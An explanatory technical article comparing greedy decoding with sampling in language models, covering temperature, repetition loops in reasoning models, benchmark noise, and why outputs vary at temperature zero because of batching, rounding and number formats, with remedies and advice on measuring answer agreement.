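OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, warns that support for settings differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a programmer who requested a temperature of 0.1 quotes the resulting error message, which gives 1 as the only supported value. Google Cloud's documentation describes temperature and top-p as settings the user can choose. Because the rules differ between models, the guide to the exact model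 is the place to check them. Anthropic's *Migration guides*, for example, lists separate guides for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

Users can't always switch the reasoning off either. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) report in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that three leading developers' flagship models no longer allow this. Anthropic instead offers an effort setting, from low to max, which changes how many tokens the model uses for a request but doesn't make the token choices greedy.

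Users of open-weight models can choose between greedy decoding and sampling because they run the decoding software themselves. Nearly all the evidence comparing the two methods therefore comes from open-weight models, most of them small.

### Where greedy decoding comes out ahead

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, found that greedy decoding beat sampling on most of the tasks they tested. The result held across model sizes and across alignment methods, which train a model to follow people's instructions and preferences. They also found that alignment can make a model's samples vary less.

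Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured the advantage in *Hard or Just Unreached?*. They tested four open-weight models on 1,000 questions from each of GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects). Each model answered every question once greedily and six times by sampling, at temperature 0.7 with a nucleus cutoff of 0.9. The table shows greedy accuracy minus the average accuracy of a single sample, in percentage points.

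| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | +0.1 | +1.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.2 | +2.8 | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | +1.0 | +1.9 | +1.1 |

The average advantage is 1.2 points. In six of the twelve pairs, greedy decoding also beat the best of the six sampling runs.

The distribution of a model's answers explains why greedy decoding can be more accurate than sampling a single answer. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly 80% of the time. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 80% of the time. Sampling once per question gets 56 + 6 = 62 right on average, while always returning the most likely answer would get 70. Greedy decoding doesn't always return the most likely answer, as the three-route example showed, so it may gain only part of those 8 points.

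Zhou and colleagues conclude that a greedy answer is closer to one more sample than to a separate way of solving problems. Of the questions that all six samples got wrong, greedy decoding solved at most 9%.

Greedy decoding's advantage is larger and more consistent for questions about images. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on MMMU (academic subjects), ChartQA (reading charts) and BLINK (visual common sense), comparing greedy decoding with six sampling rules at temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 2. In 24 of the 27 combinations of model, test and temperature, greedy decoding beat the best sampling rule by more than that rule's standard deviation over four runs. The result is fairly strong because they reported each sampling rule at the setting that scored best on the same questions, which favours sampling.

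Sampling clearly beat greedy decoding in only one case, and the margin was small. On MMMU at temperature 1, the older model LLaVA-1.5 scored 35.7% with nucleus sampling and 34.8% with greedy decoding, a difference of about eight answers on the 900-question test.

Chen and colleagues also examined 177 chart questions that greedy decoding got right and top-k sampling got wrong. Only 2.5% of the sampled answers differed slightly from the correct answer but meant the same thing. Many of the wrong numbers were far off, in one case 26,000 instead of 2.6. Some answers were the wrong kind, such as "Yes" to a question that asked for a number.

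### When a greedy answer is provably the better bet

Chen and colleagues prove that greedy decoding is at least as accurate as sampling under a certain condition. The condition compares the probability the model gives an answer (its confidence) with the true chance that the answer is right. The average gap between the two is the calibration error.

Suppose a model always gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. The greedy answer has a confidence of 0.8. A sampled answer has an average confidence of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, because sampling sometimes picks the less likely answer. If the calibration error is 0.05 for each method, greedy answers are right at least 75% of the time and sampled answers at most 73%. In general, greedy decoding is at least as accurate as sampling if its lead in confidence, here 0.12, is at least the sum of the two calibration errors.

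The proof assumes that greedy decoding returns the model's most probable answer, which is nearly always true when the answer is one token long. Visual questions fit this assumption well, since about 89% of the answers in VQAv2, a common test set, are single tokens. The proof doesn't cover long worked solutions in which greedy decoding misses the most probable answer. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still do better with greedy decoding. The calibration errors can be estimated from a set of questions with known answers, but testing both methods on those questions would show directly which is more accurate.

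### Temperature often matters more than the choice of rule

Zhou and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling that had limited randomness. Sampling at temperature 1 can lower accuracy much more. In *Beyond Sharpening*, Fan (2026) had five models answer 300 MATH problems, drawing 16 samples per problem at each of two temperatures. The figures are the average accuracy of a single sample.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.6 |
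|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 30.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.3% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning mode off | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 71.4% | 73.3% |

The first three models lose between 7 and 15 points at temperature 1, and the last two lose 2 points or less. Training may account for much of this difference. Fan trained the first model in the table further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. Before this training, the model scored 12.7 points lower at temperature 1 than at 0.6 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Afterward, the gap was 4.3 points. The training had concentrated the model's probability on fewer answers, much as a low temperature does.

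This may be why a fixed temperature of 1 is acceptable for commercial reasoning models, which also go through a lot of reinforcement learning. That is an inference from one small model, since nobody outside the companies can compare greedy decoding with sampling on Claude Opus 5.

Some conclusions hardly depend on the decoding setting. Ariel and colleagues measured how much models gain from writing out their reasoning. When they replaced greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 0.7, the gains of five models on MATH-500 changed by less than a point.

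### Reasoning models that loop

The last model in Fan's table, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is a small reasoning model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy was 73.3% at temperature 0.6 but only 61.7% with greedy decoding. Of its greedy failures, 92% hit the limit on text length. When Fan interrupted these unfinished texts at various points and forced an answer, 54.8% of them produced the correct one at some point, so the model had often reached a solution but continued generating text instead of giving its answer.

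Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is an extreme case, scoring 12.7% with greedy decoding and 31.5% at temperature 0.6. Repetition loops filled 63% of its greedy texts. After only 25 steps of reinforcement learning, its greedy score on MATH-500 rose from 9.4% to 63.4%. Fan attributes the gain to fixing these loops, so the low greedy score was a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability.

Roush and colleagues found the same problem in newer and larger models. Under greedy decoding, these models' reasoning ended in a loop more than half the time. The table shows accuracy on 123 problems from two mathematics competitions, averaged over six reasoning models with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. Greedy decoding scored 30.6%.

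| Sampling rule | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 42.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 41.7% | 41.8% | 36.0% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 41.2% | 39.6% | 40.2% |

Nearly every entry beats greedy decoding, most by 6 points or more. On a second set of problems, top-nσ led greedy decoding by up to 16 points. Only 3% to 21% of the reasoning texts looped under top-nσ, even though it keeps just one token at more than half of all steps. Evidently, an occasional choice between tokens is often enough to break a loop.

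A sampling rule can still exclude too many tokens. P-less sampling keeps only tokens whose probability is at least the chance that two random draws from the model's distribution would give the same token. It scored 31.2% at temperature 0.6, barely more than greedy decoding, and 37.5% at temperature 1.3, where it keeps more tokens.

Sampling doesn't always prevent looping. When Roush and colleagues forced ten models to keep writing up to 16,000 tokens, even past the point where they would have stopped, 95% to 100% of the texts sampled at temperature 1 with a nucleus, min-p or top-nσ cutoff ended in a loop. Compressing a model can also make it loop despite sampling. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3 models at the developers' recommended temperature of 0.6, but stored each parameter in 2 bits instead of the usual 16. The 8-billion-parameter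 model scored 17.2% on MATH-500. Adding a program that detected repetition, and then either used an answer the model had already given or passed the problem to the uncompressed model, raised the score to 74.2%.

Sampling the reasoning and then decoding only the final answer greedily keeps some of the benefits of both methods. Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a visual reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. Scores were higher than with sampling throughout in 17 of 18 combinations of sampling rule and test, mostly by less than a point. The gains are small because the answer is usually close to certain once the reasoning is complete. Fully greedy decoding did about as well as sampling for this model, so not every reasoning model has a serious looping problem.

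### High temperatures and software agents

Raising the temperature to escape loops can also make answers worse, as the table shows for nucleus sampling at 1.3. The harm is greatest for software agents. Roush and colleagues had an agent based on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model try to fix 100 reported faults in real programs, and they used each program's own tests to check the fixes. At temperature 1, the agent fixed 33 to 37 faults with every sampling rule. At temperature 2, it fixed none with top-k or nucleus sampling, but 51 with top-nσ.

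The researchers then drew 100 new faults and added two larger models. At temperature 2, the three agents fixed 46, 62 and 53 faults with top-nσ and none with nucleus sampling. But the result depends partly on the model family. Agents based on Gemma-4-31B fixed about half the faults at temperature 1.5 under every rule, apparently because that model's probabilities stay concentrated at high temperatures.

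Models also retrieve information from long documents less reliably at high temperatures. Roush and colleagues hid 16 short codes in text from novels, up to a million tokens long, and asked models to find them. With a million tokens and a temperature of 1.5, models found 75% of the codes with top-nσ sampling and 59% with nucleus sampling. At temperature 1, they found about the same share with either method.

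### Why a random draw costs more at some tokens

One random draw can ruin an arithmetic solution and another can leave it unharmed. "First" and "to begin" may lead to the same calculation, but 20 and 30 don't lead to the same sum. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, define the sampling risk at a given point in a text as

risk = R(greedy) − average R(sampled token)

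R is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The risk of sampling a token is the expected value of R when the model completes the text greedily from that point, minus its expected value when the model draws one token at random and completes the rest greedily. Suppose the greedy token has a probability of 0.7 and leads to the right answer, while all the alternatives lead to wrong ones. The risk is then 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

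In one example, a model adds up the cost of a girl's football kit. For the price of the boots, greedy decoding picks 20, which leads to the correct total of 115. If sampling picks 30 instead, the model continues with "30 − 20 = 10", takes 10 as the price and reaches 105 through steps that follow sensibly from the wrong number.

Troshin and colleagues took 100 arithmetic solutions that Llama-3.1-8B had got right with greedy decoding. Wherever the top token was a whole number, they measured the risk that sampling at that point would lead to a wrong answer. Sampling tended to cause errors at some of these points, and the risk was higher where the model spread its probability over more tokens. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the risk from the model's internal state. Their decoder, selective sampling, picks the greedy token where the classifier predicts a high risk and samples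 elsewhere. It differed little from min-p sampling up to a temperature of 0.5, but gave a better combination of accuracy and variety at higher temperatures.

The method can detect only the harm from sampling, because it starts from solutions that greedy decoding got right. A random token can either leave such a solution correct or make it wrong, so the risk is never negative. When greedy decoding gets a solution wrong, a random token can also lead to a correct answer.

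Fan's results suggest that the risky points are also harder to find than this study implies. Across five models, the spread of token probabilities identified the decisive steps of a solution with a score of only 0.53 to 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fan also inserted single tokens that had turned a wrong greedy solution into a right one, then let the model sample the rest at temperature 1. The success rate changed by −1 to +4 points. A token that decides whether one greedy solution is right may therefore have little effect on the many other solutions the model could write from the same point. Good evidence supports selective sampling for arithmetic at high temperatures, but a user can safely ignore it at temperatures of 0.5 or below.

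### Why one run is a noisy score

A difference of one or two points between decoding rules can easily be due to chance. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 46.4% and 50.2% on the same 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with the same settings, depending only on the random seed. Someone who ran the test once with each of two seeds could have reported an improvement of nearly 4 points without changing the settings.

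A benchmark score has two sources of error. Sampling error comes from the random draws, and would disappear if the model answered each question infinitely many times. Question error comes from the choice of questions, since another set of the same kind would be slightly easier or harder. If question i has a probability pᵢ of getting a right answer, and the model answers n questions K times each, the standard error of the average score is

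SE = √( V₁/n + V₂/(nK) )

V₁ is the variance of pᵢ across questions, and V₂ is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance from the draws. Only the V₂ term shrinks with more runs.

Suppose a test has 200 questions. The model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of them, a 50% chance on 30% of them and a 10% chance on the remaining 20%. Its expected score is 62%. V₂ is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.138, and V₁ is 0.098. The standard errors, in percentage points, are as follows.

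| Runs per question | Sampling error | Question error | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a single run that scores 62% is compatible with a true score from 55% to 69%. Averaging four runs halves the sampling error, but going from 4 to 16 runs barely reduces the total error, so after four runs it helps more to add questions than runs.

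The sampling error is enough for a claim about how the model does on these 200 questions, but a claim about how it would do on other questions like them requires the last column.

The standard error can be calculated from real data by averaging the K results for each question, then dividing the standard deviation of the 200 averages by √200. The result includes both errors. A common mistake is to treat the 16 × 200 = 3,200 answers as if they came from 3,200 different questions, which would give a standard error of 0.9 points instead of 2.3.

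Greedy decoding has no error from token sampling as long as the logits stay the same from run to run, but its score is no more precise than that of a single sampled run. Each answer is either right or wrong, so at 62% accuracy on 200 questions, both scores have a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or 3.4 percentage points. A second greedy run would give the same score and wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how the model would do on other questions.

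### Comparing two decoding rules fairly

Greedy decoding and sampling are best compared question by question on the same set, because hard questions then lower both scores. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, only greedy decoding gets 90 right, only a single sample gets another 70 right, and the two have the same result on the rest. Greedy decoding leads by 2 points. The standard error of this paired difference is √((0.16 − 0.02²) / 1,000), or 1.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to +4.5 and doesn't rule out that sampling is as good. If the two scores were near 60% and came from different sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 2.2 points.

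*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared ways of prompting small Qwen2.5 models on 150 mathematics questions per test, with the same questions for every method. The paired standard errors ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 points, so most differences under about 3 points were too small to detect. With 1,000 questions, the standard errors would be about 0.5 to 1.2 points.

By that rough measure, greedy decoding's 2.8-point lead for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH is probably real, while a 1-point lead could be chance. But greedy decoding was ahead in ten of the twelve pairs, which is hard to explain by chance. The pairs share three benchmarks, so they are not independent tests, but a small general advantage for greedy decoding is still the most likely explanation.

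### Choosing by task and model

These starting points follow from the evidence when only one answer will be used.

| Model and task | Setting to try first |
|---|---|
| Commercial reasoning model with fixed settings | The default |
| No long reasoning; short answer, label or multiple choice | Greedy |
| No long reasoning; worked solution | Greedy, or a temperature up to 0.7 with a cutoff |
| Open-weight reasoning model | The developer's recommended temperature, such as 0.6 for Qwen3 |
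| Software agent | A temperature of 1 or below |
| Stories and other varied writing | Sampling with a cutoff |

The row for open-ended writing is the least certain. Greedy decoding made GPT-2 repeat itself, and it gives the same story every time. But when Chen and colleagues tested detailed image captions, greedy decoding scored 11.8 for relative quality, while the best of six sampling rules scored 5.8. A caption has to match the picture, so it allows less variation than a story does. The researchers present the result as narrow, since it comes from one benchmark and one model, but it suggests that a task can need long text without much randomness.

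Testing both methods on a few hundred questions from the user's own work, with known answers, is a better guide than any general table. Reply length is worth checking before accuracy. If many greedy replies reach the length limit, the model is probably looping, and a moderate temperature will help more than a higher limit. If few do, the paired comparison shows whether sampling lowers accuracy. If the interval for the difference in accuracy includes zero, greedy decoding still has the advantage that someone else can usually rerun the question and get the same answer, though small numerical differences in hardware calculations can sometimes change the reply.

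## Why answers can differ with sampling switched off

Greedy decoding often gives different text for the same request, even though it makes no random draws. Anthropic warns customers that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. The decoding rule still picks the top token every time, but the logits can change slightly between requests because computers round numbers and because a server processes each request alongside other people's.

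### From a rounding error to a different word

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000 after each addition and ends with 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets 1000 and 8, and their sum of 1008 rounds to 1010. The exact total is 1012. The number formats used in practice keep more digits, but a model performs a huge number of such sums for every token.

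The order depends partly on how busy the server is. A server groups requests into a batch and processes them together on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip with many cores that work in parallel. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each request has a row of four numbers to add. If the batch holds one request, the software splits its row between two cores, and each core adds one pair. If the batch holds four requests, there are enough rows to keep both cores busy, so each core adds complete rows from left to right. In the three-digit example, a request would get 1010 if it ran alone and 1000 in a batch of four.

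A different word can follow in four steps:

1. The new order of addition changes the last digits of the logits.
2. If the second-highest logit gains more on the highest than the gap between them, the two swap places. With logits of 12.00 and 11.97, it is enough for the first to fall by 0.02 and the second to rise by 0.02.
3. Greedy decoding picks the new top token.
4. The model computes every later token from a different context.

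*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model's most probable word changed when the model ran on a different computer set-up. On one set-up, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

### A thousand runs of one prompt

The best-known measurement comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New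 York City", and the other differences appeared later.

The lab then replaced the standard operations with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical.

A server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same replies, but users can't see or control what others send, so the variation looks random to them. Many people attribute it instead to concurrency. GPU cores run in an unpredictable order, so if each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition changes from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab agrees that some operations work this way, but points out that a model generating text normally uses none of them. The software either has each core compute complete sums or combines the parts in a fixed order. When the lab ran the same matrix multiplication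 1,000 times on the same data, every result matched to the last bit.

Later work supports this account. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also describes unordered additions as uncommon when modern language models generate text, and in several experiments, repeating a request alone under identical conditions produced no variation.

The order of addition can also change when nobody else is using the server. Many servers save the intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when a later request begins in the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this by sending greedy requests one at a time. Repeated runs matched in every token and every probability in all ten configurations when reuse was switched off, but replies often differed from those computed from scratch when it was on. In a test of 80 multi-step tasks that involved operating software tools, Qwen2.5-7B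 took a different course in 37.4% of tasks at 16-bit precision and in 82.5% with its parameters compressed to four bits. On school arithmetic problems, some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, with no detectable net effect on accuracy.

*Vosti* (2026) lists other time-saving features that can change the results, such as splitting a long prompt into chunks or drafting several tokens ahead and then checking them.

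### How small the logit gap has to be

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, November 2026) measures how close two logits must be for batching to swap their order. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on the same texts alone and in a batch of 32, and compared the top token at 32,640 steps. It changed at 62 of them (0.19%), all with a logit gap below 0.05, which means the top token was at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up. Only 1,405 steps had a gap that small, and the top token changed at 4.4% of those. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing.

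A rate of 0.19% per token has a large effect on long texts. If every token had the same independent risk, 17% of 100-token replies and 85% of 1,000-token replies would change.

The limit of 0.05 doesn't apply everywhere, because the size of the shifts depends on the number format. Models usually run in one of two 16-bit formats, float16 or bfloat16. Float16 stores 10 binary digits of a number's fractional part, while bfloat16 stores 7 and covers a wider range of values. The 32-bit format, float32, stores 23. Each extra digit halves the distance between neighbouring numbers, so the steps in bfloat16 should be 2³ = 8 times as large as in float16, and those in float16 should be 2¹³ = 8,192 times as large as in float32. The smallest shifts that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured had exactly these ratios. The table comes from a separate run, so its float16 count differs from the 62 above.

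| Format | Smallest shift in the logit gap | Changed tokens in 32,640 steps |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| float16 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0625 | 320 |

In later bfloat16 tests on arithmetic problems, tokens changed at gaps of up to 0.875.

The effect also varied erratically with text length. For one version of the model in bfloat16, batches of 8 or 16 shifted the logit gap at about 54% of steps when the texts were 384 tokens long. At 512 tokens, no batch size in the test shifted it, because the software happened to add in the same order at that length. Someone who tested only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that the problem didn't exist.

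Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried training the model to produce fewer near-ties. They added a penalty of max(0, m − gap), which applies only when the logit gap is smaller than a chosen margin m. After training without the penalty, 53.8% of GSM8K replies differed between running alone and running in a batch of 32. With the penalty at the largest of three margins, 38.1% differed, but accuracy was 33.1% instead of 35.9%. Across the three margins, the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points, although the smallest drop could be due to chance.

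The training made swaps rarer but didn't reduce the gap at which they could occur, because that depends on the hardware. The benefit also didn't carry over from arithmetic to programming. For most users, the training isn't worth losing almost three points of accuracy, since more than a third of replies still change.

### Changing the hardware or the number format

Other things besides batching vary between computers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They tested one of the models, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. In bfloat16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. For comparison, the share of heads in 30 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 9.13 points. In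 float32, the model's accuracy was the same on every set-up.

AIME is a small test in which each problem is worth 3.3 points, so it makes the effect look larger than it usually is. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the standard deviation of the same model's score in bfloat16 was 1.04 points. The set-ups still produced different texts for more than 90% of those problems in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32. Reasoning models are affected more because they write so much. The length of this model's AIME replies had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the set-ups, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning.

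Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models in bfloat16 and float16 on the same hardware, changing only the number format. Between 49% and 100% of replies differed, depending on the model and the test. The team also examined the steps where replies from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, diverged. In 30 of 59 cases, bfloat16 had rounded the top two logits to the same number. In replies that agreed, the median gap between the top two logits at comparable steps was 5.9. Rounding errors had built up inside the model to about the same extent in both groups, so the size of the gap determined whether they changed the reply.

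The final answers differed less often than the full texts. TinyLlama gave identical texts for 41% of GSM8K problems but the same final answer for 58%. Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical programs for only 26.2% of the tasks in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, but the two versions had the same test outcome on 97.6% of the tasks.

Answers can also change while the score stays almost the same. On 100 GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 27% in bfloat16 and 28% in float16, but 19 results differed. It got 9 problems right only in bfloat16 and 10 right only in float16. Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 66%, had only 2% of its results change. A company that moves a model to new hardware may see the same benchmark score even though some customers get different answers.

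### Remedies and their costs

Batch-invariant operations are the most thorough remedy for variation from batching. They use one order of addition for every batch size, so they can't switch to the fastest method for each size. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, generating 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the lab's first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% for the same size of model. Zhao and colleagues found that servers running much larger models produced up to 74% less text per second. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on the model and the software. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, users of that program can turn the feature on with a single setting, but it is still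 in beta.

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps most of the fast operations and holds the batch size constant instead. It processes each prompt alone, then fills empty places in the batch with dummy entries while the model generates text. One generation step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard operations, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun.

Another remedy is to compute in float32, which roughly doubles memory use and running time. This makes swaps very rare but doesn't eliminate them. Yuan and colleagues propose a variant, LayerCast, which stores the model's parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies differed across set-ups.

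Some methods do extra computation only where it is likely to matter. Du and colleagues recomputed the logits in float32 whenever the gap was below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of steps. This raised TinyLlama's share of identical GSM8K replies from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time, but the benefit disappeared with eight or more requests in a batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a system called LLM-42, which generates text the fast way, checks it with a fixed-order calculation, and goes back if the results differ. Its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need identical output.

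Most of these guarantees no longer hold when the setup changes. CoRun's guarantee requires the hardware, software, number format and number of GPUs to stay the same. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* removes the last of these limits with operations that give identical results on different numbers of GPUs. The simplest way to reproduce a few answers exactly is to send the requests one at a time to an otherwise idle server with prompt caching switched off.

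### How to test a deployment

LMSYS published a reproducible test for SGLang. It sends the same prompt in batches of different sizes, mixes short and long prompts in one batch, and uses prompts that share beginnings of different lengths. In 50 trials of each variation, Qwen3-8B produced up to 18 different texts from one prompt in normal mode, but always the same text in deterministic mode.

Someone who runs their own server can do the following at temperature 0:

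1. Send one request repeatedly with no other traffic and with prompt reuse switched off. If these replies differ, something other than batching or saved prompts is the cause.
2. Send it again in batches of several sizes, mixed with short and long requests.
3. Switch prompt reuse on, and send several prompts that begin in the same way.
4. Repeat the test with several prompt lengths and with long replies.

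The texts and the final answers need separate comparisons, because a change in wording may not matter. If one reply in 100 differs, 50 independent trials have a 61% chance of missing the difference, and 300 trials have a 5% chance. Customers of a commercial API can't control the batch, so the best they can do is send the same request many times at different hours.

### What a fixed seed controls

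A seed fixes the random numbers for sampling but not the logits, and it has no effect on greedy decoding. In the earlier bus example, "late" covered the range from 0 to 0.50, so a random number of 0.4999 selected it. If rounding lowers the probability of "late" to 0.4998, the same random number selects "full". Seeded sampling can therefore select a different token even when the top token is twice as probable as the next one, if the random number is very close to the boundary between two tokens' ranges.

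Batching can also change which random number a request receives. SGLang's deterministic mode avoids this by calculating the random numbers from each request's seed. Because the mode also keeps the logits fixed, the same seed gives the same text at any temperature.

Commercial services offer weaker guarantees. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes the seed as a "best effort". The company also provides a code, the system fingerprint, that changes when it updates its servers' configuration. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, outputs should mostly be identical. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers the same features, says that some variation is still "not uncommon" even when all three match. The seed option may also be discontinued. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reports that the company has marked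 it as deprecated in one interface and left it out of another.

A seed controls even less of the variation between runs of a software agent. Hydari and Iqbal note that it can't stop a web page or a database record from changing between two runs.

### The argument against identical output

Thinking Machines Lab treats this variation as a fault to fix. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that making every reply identical does harm, because a model defines a distribution over possible replies and a fixed reply shows only one of them. Their strongest example is safety testing. If a model gives a dangerous reply to some prompt 1% of the time, a greedy test will probably never show it, but a million sampled replies would include about 10,000 dangerous ones.

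They also tested 17 models on reworded versions of four language-understanding tasks, and divided the accuracy on the reworded questions by the accuracy on the originals. For Claude, the ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with one greedy reply per question, and 0.85 to 0.91 with a majority vote over ten samples at temperature 0.7. This is weak evidence against deterministic decoding, because the voting alone could explain the gain.

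The argument also confuses reproducible computation with relying on a single greedy reply. Only the latter hides the answer distribution. A batch-invariant server can draw 1,000 different samples with 1,000 seeds and then reproduce any one of them exactly, which helps a safety tester who has found a rare dangerous reply.

Joshi and colleagues accept that exact reproducibility is necessary for debugging, for checking whether a software update has changed a model's behaviour, and for some reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab has evidence for its importance in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own replies. The program that generates the replies and the program that trains the model often compute slightly different probabilities. In the lab's experiment, training collapsed partway through when this mismatch was not corrected. When both programs gave identical results,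 training went smoothly without a correction.

For ordinary use, Joshi and colleagues recommend weaker goals, such as a stable distribution of replies or a stable meaning. These are reasonable for a chatbot, because few people would accept slower replies just to get the same wording twice.

### Why this variation is a poor measure of uncertainty

Asking a question ten times at temperature 0 reveals little about how probable an answer is. Identical greedy replies are weak evidence, as the earlier example of eleven openings showed, and numerical variation makes replies differ only when the top tokens are nearly tied. If one token decides the answer and has a probability of 60% against a single rival's 40%, the logit gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. This gap is far larger than the shifts measured in float16, so all ten replies would almost certainly agree.

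Even at a near-tie, how often greedy runs pick a token can be a poor guide to its probability. The split in the Feynman texts suggests that "Queens" and "New" had almost equal logits, so sampling at temperature 1 would have picked each about equally often. The greedy runs split 992 to 8, which probably reflects how often the server used each order of addition. Many near-ties also don't affect the answer, as with "know" and "have".

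The amount of variation also depends on the server. Switching from bfloat16 to float32 removes nearly all of it, although the model's probabilities hardly change. Changing the length of the prompt can have the same effect. Yuan and colleagues warn that researchers who ignore this numerical variation can severely overestimate a model's uncertainty. Deliberate sampling is a much better guide to that uncertainty because it draws from the answer distribution.

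## Drawing repeated answers and measuring agreement

Sampling ten replies to the same question indicates how often the model answers differently, which a single reply cannot show, but it takes up to ten times as much compute. Agreement is the share of replies that give the most common answer. It estimates how probable that answer is for one model, prompt and decoding rule. Changing the settings alone can move agreement from 60% to 100%.

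### The procedure

1. Fix the prompt, the model version and the decoding settings, and write them down.
2. Send the prompt several times, each time in a new conversation.
3. Extract the final answer from each reply.
4. Group the answers that mean the same.
5. Divide the size of the largest group by the number of samples.

In this invented example, a model is asked "In what year did the bridge open?" ten times. It replies "1932" five times, "It opened in 1932" twice, "1923" twice and "I'm not sure" once. Seven of the ten replies mean 1932, so the agreement is 70%.

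The prompt should ask for the final answer in a form that a program can extract. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026), which studied how answers vary when some information is missing, limited answers to one to three words so that differences in wording would not be mistaken for uncertainty. This limit suits factual questions, but calculations need room for working, so for those it is better to ask for a short answer on the last line.

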